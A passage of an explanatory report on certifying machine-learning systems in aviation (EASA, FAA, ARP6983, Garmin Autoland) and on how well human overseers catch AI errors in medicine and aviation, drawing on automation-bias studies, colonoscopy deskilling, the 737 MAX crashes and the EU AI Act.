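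EASA's definition of explainability includes timing as well as the amount of detail, so a thorough explanation that arrives after the decision would not meet it. A pilot may have only seconds to decide. On an approach, the message "runway not confirmed, sun glare" might be more useful than an account of which pixels mattered, because a tired pilot can understand it immediately and know to look outside.

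A display that gives reasons for every output could also make pilots more willing to accept wrong advice, as explanations often did in the medical experiments. A flight simulator is a good place to test this effect.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants much stricter limits. It told Halldale that black boxes are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation and that people must remain the only decision-makers. Taken literally, the first position would rule out most neural networks, and the second would rule out level 2. The association is right that operators need to know when a system has left its operational domain, because a network can still give confident answers outside it, but they can be warned of this without anyone understanding the network's weights.

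### Where the European rules stand

The consultation was due to last three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). EASA then listed the closing date as 10 March 2026, a month later than planned. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the group that helped draft the proposal included the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon. Aviation regulators have long drafted rules with companies because the companies have much of the expertise, but this gives them an early say in what they will have to prove.

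The specifications are generic, so they need to be connected to the rules for certifying aircraft, training crews and running air traffic control. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this work, lists 17 regulations and frameworks to amend. EASA promised a second proposal in 2026 to begin connecting them. Its September overview of recent AI work mentioned the first proposal but not a second. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the final specifications for 2027, so they are still a proposal at the end of 2026.

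In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its next guidance paper, which covers level 3 and reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) took comments on the draft until 12 August. The draft explores what later rules might contain and does not make it possible to approve such systems now.

Companies can still apply in the meantime. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* is a special condition, a requirement that the agency adds to a project when the ordinary rules do not cover a new technology. It requires the applicant to meet each relevant objective in EASA's 2024 concept paper. EASA has therefore been applying much of its approach to individual projects before turning it into general rules.

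### The American roadmap and the industry standard

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA keeps existing methods wherever they work and handles the gaps project by project, through documents called issue papers. It recommends starting with functions that can do little harm and gaining experience where the risks are lower, for example on experimental or uncrewed aircraft. It limits early approvals to "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, as opposed to "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design it.

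The American approach lets the regulator see real evidence before writing general rules, but the next applicant may not know what to expect. The European approach tells applicants the requirements sooner, but may fix them before anyone has tried to meet them. Both initially restrict machine learning to fixed networks in less critical roles. The FAA also expects developers to trace AI decisions to requirements, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, but this is difficult with trained networks.

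Both authorities hope to use a common industry standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering standards body SAE International has worked on it since 2019. The draft described in their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only networks that are trained on labelled examples (supervised learning) and do not change in service. It goes no higher than level C, so a company could not use it for a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The first edition also leaves out human factors and information security.

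The draft treats safety in machine learning as a matter of performance, so developers set thresholds and decide how much error is acceptable. This is realistic about how networks behave, but it means the standard can be only as good as the test data.

Progress on the standard has been slow. SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December and supporting material due in mid-2027.

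### What authorities have approved

The best-documented approval is for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins Aerospace, an American avionics company, built it to replace an algorithm that needed much more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. The software is level D because a bad recommendation would have only a minor effect on safety.

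Collins described the network, its operational domain, its training data and its test results to the FAA. The two then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the method in an approved issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as a notable early success. The FAA's approval covers only the method of showing compliance, and certifying a finished product is a further step.

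Collins's function was also an unusually easy case. An algorithm already existed, so engineers could calculate the right answer for any number of flights, whereas people have to label the images from a runway camera. Level D also does not require developers to trace requirements down to the code or measure how much of the code the tests have run. Collins therefore avoided the main obstacles to certifying a network, which a company will have to face at level C, where a failure could injure people.

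Europe expected to go somewhat further. Bezzecchi and colleagues anticipated EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, thought the first approved system might be one that warns pilots they are about to run off the end of a runway, followed by one that spots other aircraft. In September 2026, EASA still described AI assistance for crews as something the industry was exploring, and its overview named no approved product.

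### An aircraft that lands itself

Conventional software already has far more authority than any of these networks. Garmin's Autoland can take over a small aircraft if the pilot collapses. A passenger can activate it with a button, or it activates automatically when it detects an emergency. Autoland chooses an airport based on distance, weather, fuel and runway length, then flies there, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes and stops the engine. The FAA first certified it in May 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine propeller aircraft.

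If Autoland used machine learning, it would probably belong at level 3, which Europe's proposal does not cover. Collins's network only suggests an altitude, yet it needed a new method of approval. Autoland differs because engineers wrote the rules by which it picks an airport and flies the approach. They can trace each rule to a requirement and test it, however much authority the system has.

Autoland was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system turned itself on and landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. It broadcast an automated radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, but both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. The operator said the pilots had deliberately left the system in control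 because of icing, cloud and mountains.

The landing showed that the system could work outside a test flight, but one success in one emergency rules out only failure rates above 95%. The case for trusting Autoland still rests mainly on how engineers specified and tested it. Unlike an ordinary autopilot, Autoland is meant for emergencies in which the pilot is unconscious and nobody else can fly, so even an imperfect landing system is much better than none. That advantage disappears if the system turns on by mistake and takes control from a healthy pilot.

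## What a human overseer can catch

Most AI systems in medicine and aviation leave the final decision to a person, in the hope that she will catch errors that testing missed. Whether this improves safety depends on how many errors she catches and how often she overrules the system when it is right.

### When an overseer adds errors

Suppose a system makes one error in every 1,000 cases. Its overseer reviews every output, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct outputs. On average, in 1,000 cases she prevents 0.6 errors but turns about 10 correct outputs into mistakes, so the number of errors rises from 1 to about 10.4.

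If e is the system's error rate, c the share of errors she catches and f the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides, the error rate after oversight is:

$$e(1-c)+(1-e)f$$

| System's errors per 1,000 | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Errors per 1,000 after oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% | 10.4 |
| 1 | 90% | 1% | 10.1 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.1% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.01% | 0.5 |
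| 16 | 60% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 100 | 60% | 1% | 49.0 |

Catching a larger share of errors hardly helps when the system makes so few. To reduce total errors with the first system, an overseer who catches 60% of them would have to wrongly override fewer than about one correct output in 1,700. With a system that errs 100 times in 1,000, the original overseer cuts errors by half. With one that errs about 16 times in 1,000, she introduces as many errors as she removes.

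The two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. With the first system, her overrides are worthwhile only if each error she catches would have done about 17 times as much harm as each one she adds. A missed cancer may well be that much worse than a needless scan, so a radiologist who overrides "healthy" results to scan again could still do good. Overrides are much less likely to do good when a wrong one sends home a patient who is having a heart attack.

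Safety also depends on what happens after an override. In the example, the overseer disagrees with the system in about 10.6 cases per 1,000 and is right in only 0.6 per 1,000. If a reliable further test settled every disagreement, only the 0.4 errors per 1,000 that she missed would remain. So an overseer who can call for another check is much safer than one whose decision is final, provided there is time for the check.

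### Why better systems are harder to oversee

An overseer who reviews 100 cases a day would encounter one of the first system's errors about every two weeks. If engineers made the system ten times more accurate, she would encounter about two a year. She would then get little practice at recognising errors, and on almost every day a glance would do as well as a careful check.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models mathematically how a more accurate tool can lead its user to check less. In a simplified version, a careful check always gives the right answer but takes effort worth 20% of the benefit of being right. If the tool is 75% accurate, checking raises the user's chance of being right by 25 percentage points, so she checks every case and is always right. If the tool is 85% accurate, checking adds only 15 points, which is less than the effort is worth, so she accepts every output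 and is right 85% of the time.

The model relies on the assumption that a careful check finds the truth. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters working without AI were right only 72% of the time. They judged whether applicants' mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications were built from an international skills survey, so the applicants' real scores were known. All the recruiters who had an AI tool knew roughly how accurate it was.

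| Help from AI | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Tool right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Tool right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Tool right almost every time | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

This experiment is weak evidence that a better tool leads to worse decisions, though people often cite it as proof. The one-point difference between the two imperfect tools could easily be chance (p = 0.5). A finer score that took account of recruiters' confidence favoured the weaker tool, but only at the edge of statistical significance. The difference in time spent on each application is much clearer. Recruiters with the 85% tool took about as long as those with no tool, so the weaker tool changed their behaviour, by making them work ten seconds longer for little gain.

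Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same results. The better tool would have scored 85% alone, but recruiters lowered that to 74%. He would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one rather than look for ways to keep them alert.

The last row of the table supports him. The recruiters in that row had read that their tool was right more than 99% of the time, and had practised with it on eight applications, with feedback after each decision. They still overruled it about 15% of the time, and nearly every override was a mistake. Experienced recruiters gained less from this tool than inexperienced ones (11 points against 17), apparently because they trusted their own judgement more. But a doctor who has just examined a patient often has information that a tool lacks, unlike a recruiter reading a short application.

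### Whether skills fade

An overseer can also lose the skills she needs to catch an error. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI tool. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. All were experienced, and The Hospitalist reports that each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

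A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was not randomised. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have affected the result. Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as generating a hypothesis.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) dispute what the fall would mean if it were real. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, they prefer to call it "skill reallocation". For example, doctors who can rely on a tool to spot growths may spend more of their attention on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this reallocation harmful only if hospitals let the underlying skill disappear. Their description fits a doctor's overall work, but she must be able to spot growths unaided to notice one that the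 tool has missed.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they used it, but showed no clear benefit afterwards.

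Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off after doctors stop using the tool. That would be of little help to a hospital that uses AI every day and needs its doctors to cope when it fails. The trial was also too small to rule out a lasting loss. The range of uncertainty for the experienced doctors extends down to a detection rate of about 23%, which would be a fall almost as large as the Polish one.

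### Physicians who kept to a wrong classification

Skilled overseers can miss an error that is visible in their own results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

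The classification was meaningless. In each group, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians nevertheless gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated how well it worked on a scale from 0 to 100, giving an average of 70 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other, when the correct answer for both was 50.

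The physicians' own choices made the classification look right. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, and at those treatment rates about 65% of that group would recover, compared with only 48% of the others. To discover the error, a physician had to compare treated patients across the two groups. She had enough data to do this, since she had typically treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 others.

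In a second experiment with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47, although the correct rating was zero.

This is a clear case of automation bias, but Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have had good reason to defer. They knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the system was tested or experimental. Doctors normally do better to follow an established classification than to revise it after a few dozen patients. The experiments better support a narrower claim, that physicians who see how their patients fare will not necessarily realize that a tool is wrong, so someone has to compare the outcomes deliberately. In the first experiment, physicians' views of the AI's reliability did not significantly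 predict how they used the drug, so a survey of their trust would not have identified which of them were at risk.

### The pilots who were supposed to respond

When Boeing sought certification for the 737 MAX, it assumed that pilots would correct a fault in the plane's flight-control software, and 346 people died when two crews could not. The software, called MCAS, did not use machine learning. It was meant to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. It read only one of the plane's two sensors, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

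NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* describes how Boeing assumed pilots would respond when it assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. They would see a wheel in the cockpit turning, feel the controls grow heavier, and immediately trim the aircraft back. If the movement continued, they would recognise a known problem and follow the procedure for it, which includes switching off the electric motor that moves the tail.

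A failure that takes pilots ten seconds or more to counter can count as catastrophic and require special design safeguards, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. Boeing decided that pilots would react within four seconds, which helped put the failure in the much less severe "major" category. It did not tell the FAA about early simulator trials that had raised doubts about pilots' reactions.

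Boeing had pilots test the failure in a simulator that reproduced only the movement of the tail, not the broken sensor that would cause it. In flight, the broken sensor also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test therefore measured how pilots responded to a single clear symptom, which the crews had to find among several others.

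Three crews are known to have faced the fault. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew struggled with it until a third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told them to switch off the motor. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day, the same aircraft took off with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, the pilots countered it repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

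In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew met the same fault and apparently did switch off the motor. By then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. The flight data suggest that they later switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, even though the pilots had identified the problem and taken the main step in the procedure.

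The crews, whom some commentators blamed, included two captains with more than 5,000 hours each on Boeing 737s and an Ethiopian first officer with only 207, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that after the first crash, the FAA estimated that 99 crews in 100 would react correctly within ten seconds, but still projected up to 15 more fatal accidents over the model's service life. Together, those figures imply about 1,500 malfunctions, and even a 99% success rate is poor protection against a fault that common.

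The 99% estimate was probably far too high. If it were right, the chance of at least two of three crews failing would be about 3 in 10,000. Other crews might have coped with the fault without anyone noticing, but the estimate would be plausible only if a great many had. The NTSB concluded that the FAA's guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots.

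### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles bear directly on the overseer's job:

- Article 13 contains the transparency duty mentioned earlier. It also requires developers to supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy, known risks and oversight arrangements.
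- Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system.
- Article 86 lets a person whom certain decisions seriously affect ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

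Article 86 covers listed uses of AI, including emergency patient triage. It does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, so a woman could not rely on it to demand an explanation of her mammogram result.

The European Union has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 13 and 14. Under an amendment in force since July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

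Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, the setting and the system's degree of autonomy. It does not generally require a person to approve each output, so Vinas and colleagues overstate its strictness when they describe the Act as barring high-risk systems from operating autonomously.

### Whether the power to override is enough

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch or a limit on how many correct outputs she may wrongly override. A developer could provide a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and still leave her in the same position as the overseer in the opening example. The 737 MAX pilots could also override the automated system. CBS News reported that Boeing and the FAA both considered the aircraft's certification compliant with the rules.

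Critics of relying on oversight point to how people behave when they have this power. Buijsman cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people making risky financial decisions followed AI advice even when it contradicted both the information in front of them and their own assessment. The physicians who kept to a meaningless classification behaved similarly. Warning people about automation bias might help, but people who know about a bias may still be unable to correct it.

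*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies. Of the 87 that compared clinicians with and without AI, 76 reported a benefit from adding it. This is limited support for human oversight, because the comparisons mostly show that AI helps doctors, while the case for oversight requires that doctors improve on AI. The review also cites an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of people and AI seldom do better than both the person alone and the AI alone (full complementarity).

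A better argument for oversight is that a system's error rate can change suddenly. Suppose a fault in a scanner makes the system wrong in half of all cases. The same overseer would then cut errors from 500 to 205 per 1,000. On the earlier figures, she would do more good than harm overall if the fault occurred on more than about 3% of days. She would probably do even better, because she would soon notice that something was wrong and stop using the system.

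This argument supports giving overseers the power to stop the system more than having them review every output. A hospital could let the system work alone on ordinary days and have staff watch for signs of a fault, such as a sudden rise in the share of patients it flags. The hospital would still need people who could do the work themselves after switching the system off.

### Making oversight work better

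Hospitals could have doctors record their own view before seeing the system's output. The experiments on the timing of advice suggest that this does not reliably raise accuracy, but it lets the hospital check that view later.

Sending people only the cases where the system is uncertain makes better use of their attention. Suppose the system in the opening example refers its 20 least certain cases in every 1,000 to the overseer, and these contain 80% of its errors. One in 25 of the cases she reviews would then contain an error, instead of one in 1,000. With the same skill as before, she would reduce total errors per 1,000 cases from 1 to about 0.7, instead of raising them to 10.4.

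However, uncertain cases are likely to be hard for her too. If she wrongly overrode 5% of the correct outputs among them, errors would rise to about 1.5. She would also never see the system's most confident mistakes. The Swedish MASAI trial is the best evidence that a hospital can safely concentrate people's effort on selected cases. It kept double reading for the examinations with the highest risk scores, although a person still read every mammogram.

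Planted errors could keep overseers alert and show how many errors they catch. A hospital would occasionally insert a case with a known wrong output, record whether the overseer noticed, and correct the output before it could affect a patient. Real errors are too rare for the hospital to measure an overseer's catch rate quickly. If an overseer caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the hospital could estimate her catch rate at between about 46% and 74%. There is little direct evidence on how well such drills work with medical AI. If planted errors are easier to recognise than real ones, they will make oversight look better than it is, as Boeing's simulator tests illustrate.

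Practice without AI might preserve the skills that overseers need. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the system switched off, and separately auditing doctors' performance with and without it. This is sensible if skills fade, but nobody has yet shown that a particular amount of practice prevents the decline. A hospital would also have to consider whether patients examined during those periods were receiving worse care.

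Overseers also need enough time and authority to act. A radiologist with less than three minutes per patient cannot investigate many disagreements, and a pilot with four seconds can do little more than react. The third pilot on the Lion Air flight may have recognised the fault partly because he was not busy flying the aircraft. But extra time does not guarantee better decisions. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent 50% longer on each application for little gain. The overseer needs something useful to do with the time, such as examining the patient or ordering another test.

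Even with these measures, developers still need to test the person and the system together. The FDA and its partners include the performance of the human-AI team among their guiding principles for medical devices that use machine learning. Developers should compare the system alone, the person alone and the two combined, because a good result for one is weak evidence of how well the others will perform.

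Once a system is in use, a hospital can check the value of oversight with little data. When the overseer accepts the output, the result is the same as it would have been without her, so the hospital needs to establish the truth only in the cases she overrides and count how often she was right. In the opening example, that means following up about 11 cases in every 1,000, and she would be wrong in 10 of them. The hospital would learn within a few thousand cases that her overrides were doing more harm than good, unless the errors she caught were much more serious than the ones she caused.

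### When to remove the human step

Removing the human step is safer when overrides do more harm than good and the hospital cannot improve them. This is most likely if the system has a very low error rate in a narrow domain, the overseer sees only the information the system has already used, and her decision is final. Removing a person who has too little time to respond also makes sense, but only if something else can make the system's failures safe. Boeing could not have made the 737 MAX safer by telling pilots to leave MCAS alone, because the plane needed a design that did not let one faulty sensor push the nose down repeatedly.

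A person should keep the final decision if she regularly has relevant information that the system lacks. For example, a clinician may know that her patient has just lost his home, or a pilot may see that the runway is blocked. She should also keep it if the system's accuracy was measured on different patients or in different conditions from those she faces, because its true error rate may be high enough for her overrides to help.

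A hospital could restrict a radiologist's power to override the system without removing it. For example, it could let the radiologist order more tests for a woman the system had cleared, but require a second opinion before the radiologist dismissed a cancer the system suspected. That would limit the harm from wrong overrides while keeping most of the benefit of the correct ones.

Hospitals may hesitate to remove a reviewer because it would then be unclear who answers for an error. Keeping her is a poor solution if she signs off hundreds of outputs she cannot realistically check. She would take the blame for mistakes she could not have prevented, and the people who could have prevented them by testing the system better or limiting its use would have less reason to do so.

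People should be held responsible for what they can control. A developer can answer for how its system performs within the stated domain. The maker of the retinal screening system IDx-DR, for example, does so by accepting liability in its contracts. European law is moving in this direction. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A person harmed by a defective AI system will be able to claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence, but will still have to show that the system was defective and caused the harm.

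The hospital remains responsible for what it controls, including which patients it uses the system on, whether it installs updates safely and whether it investigates signs of failure. A doctor who overrides the system should answer for that decision if she had the time, information and authority to make it properly. If a patient is harmed when no doctor was involved, the hospital must still be able to tell him what happened and who will put it right.
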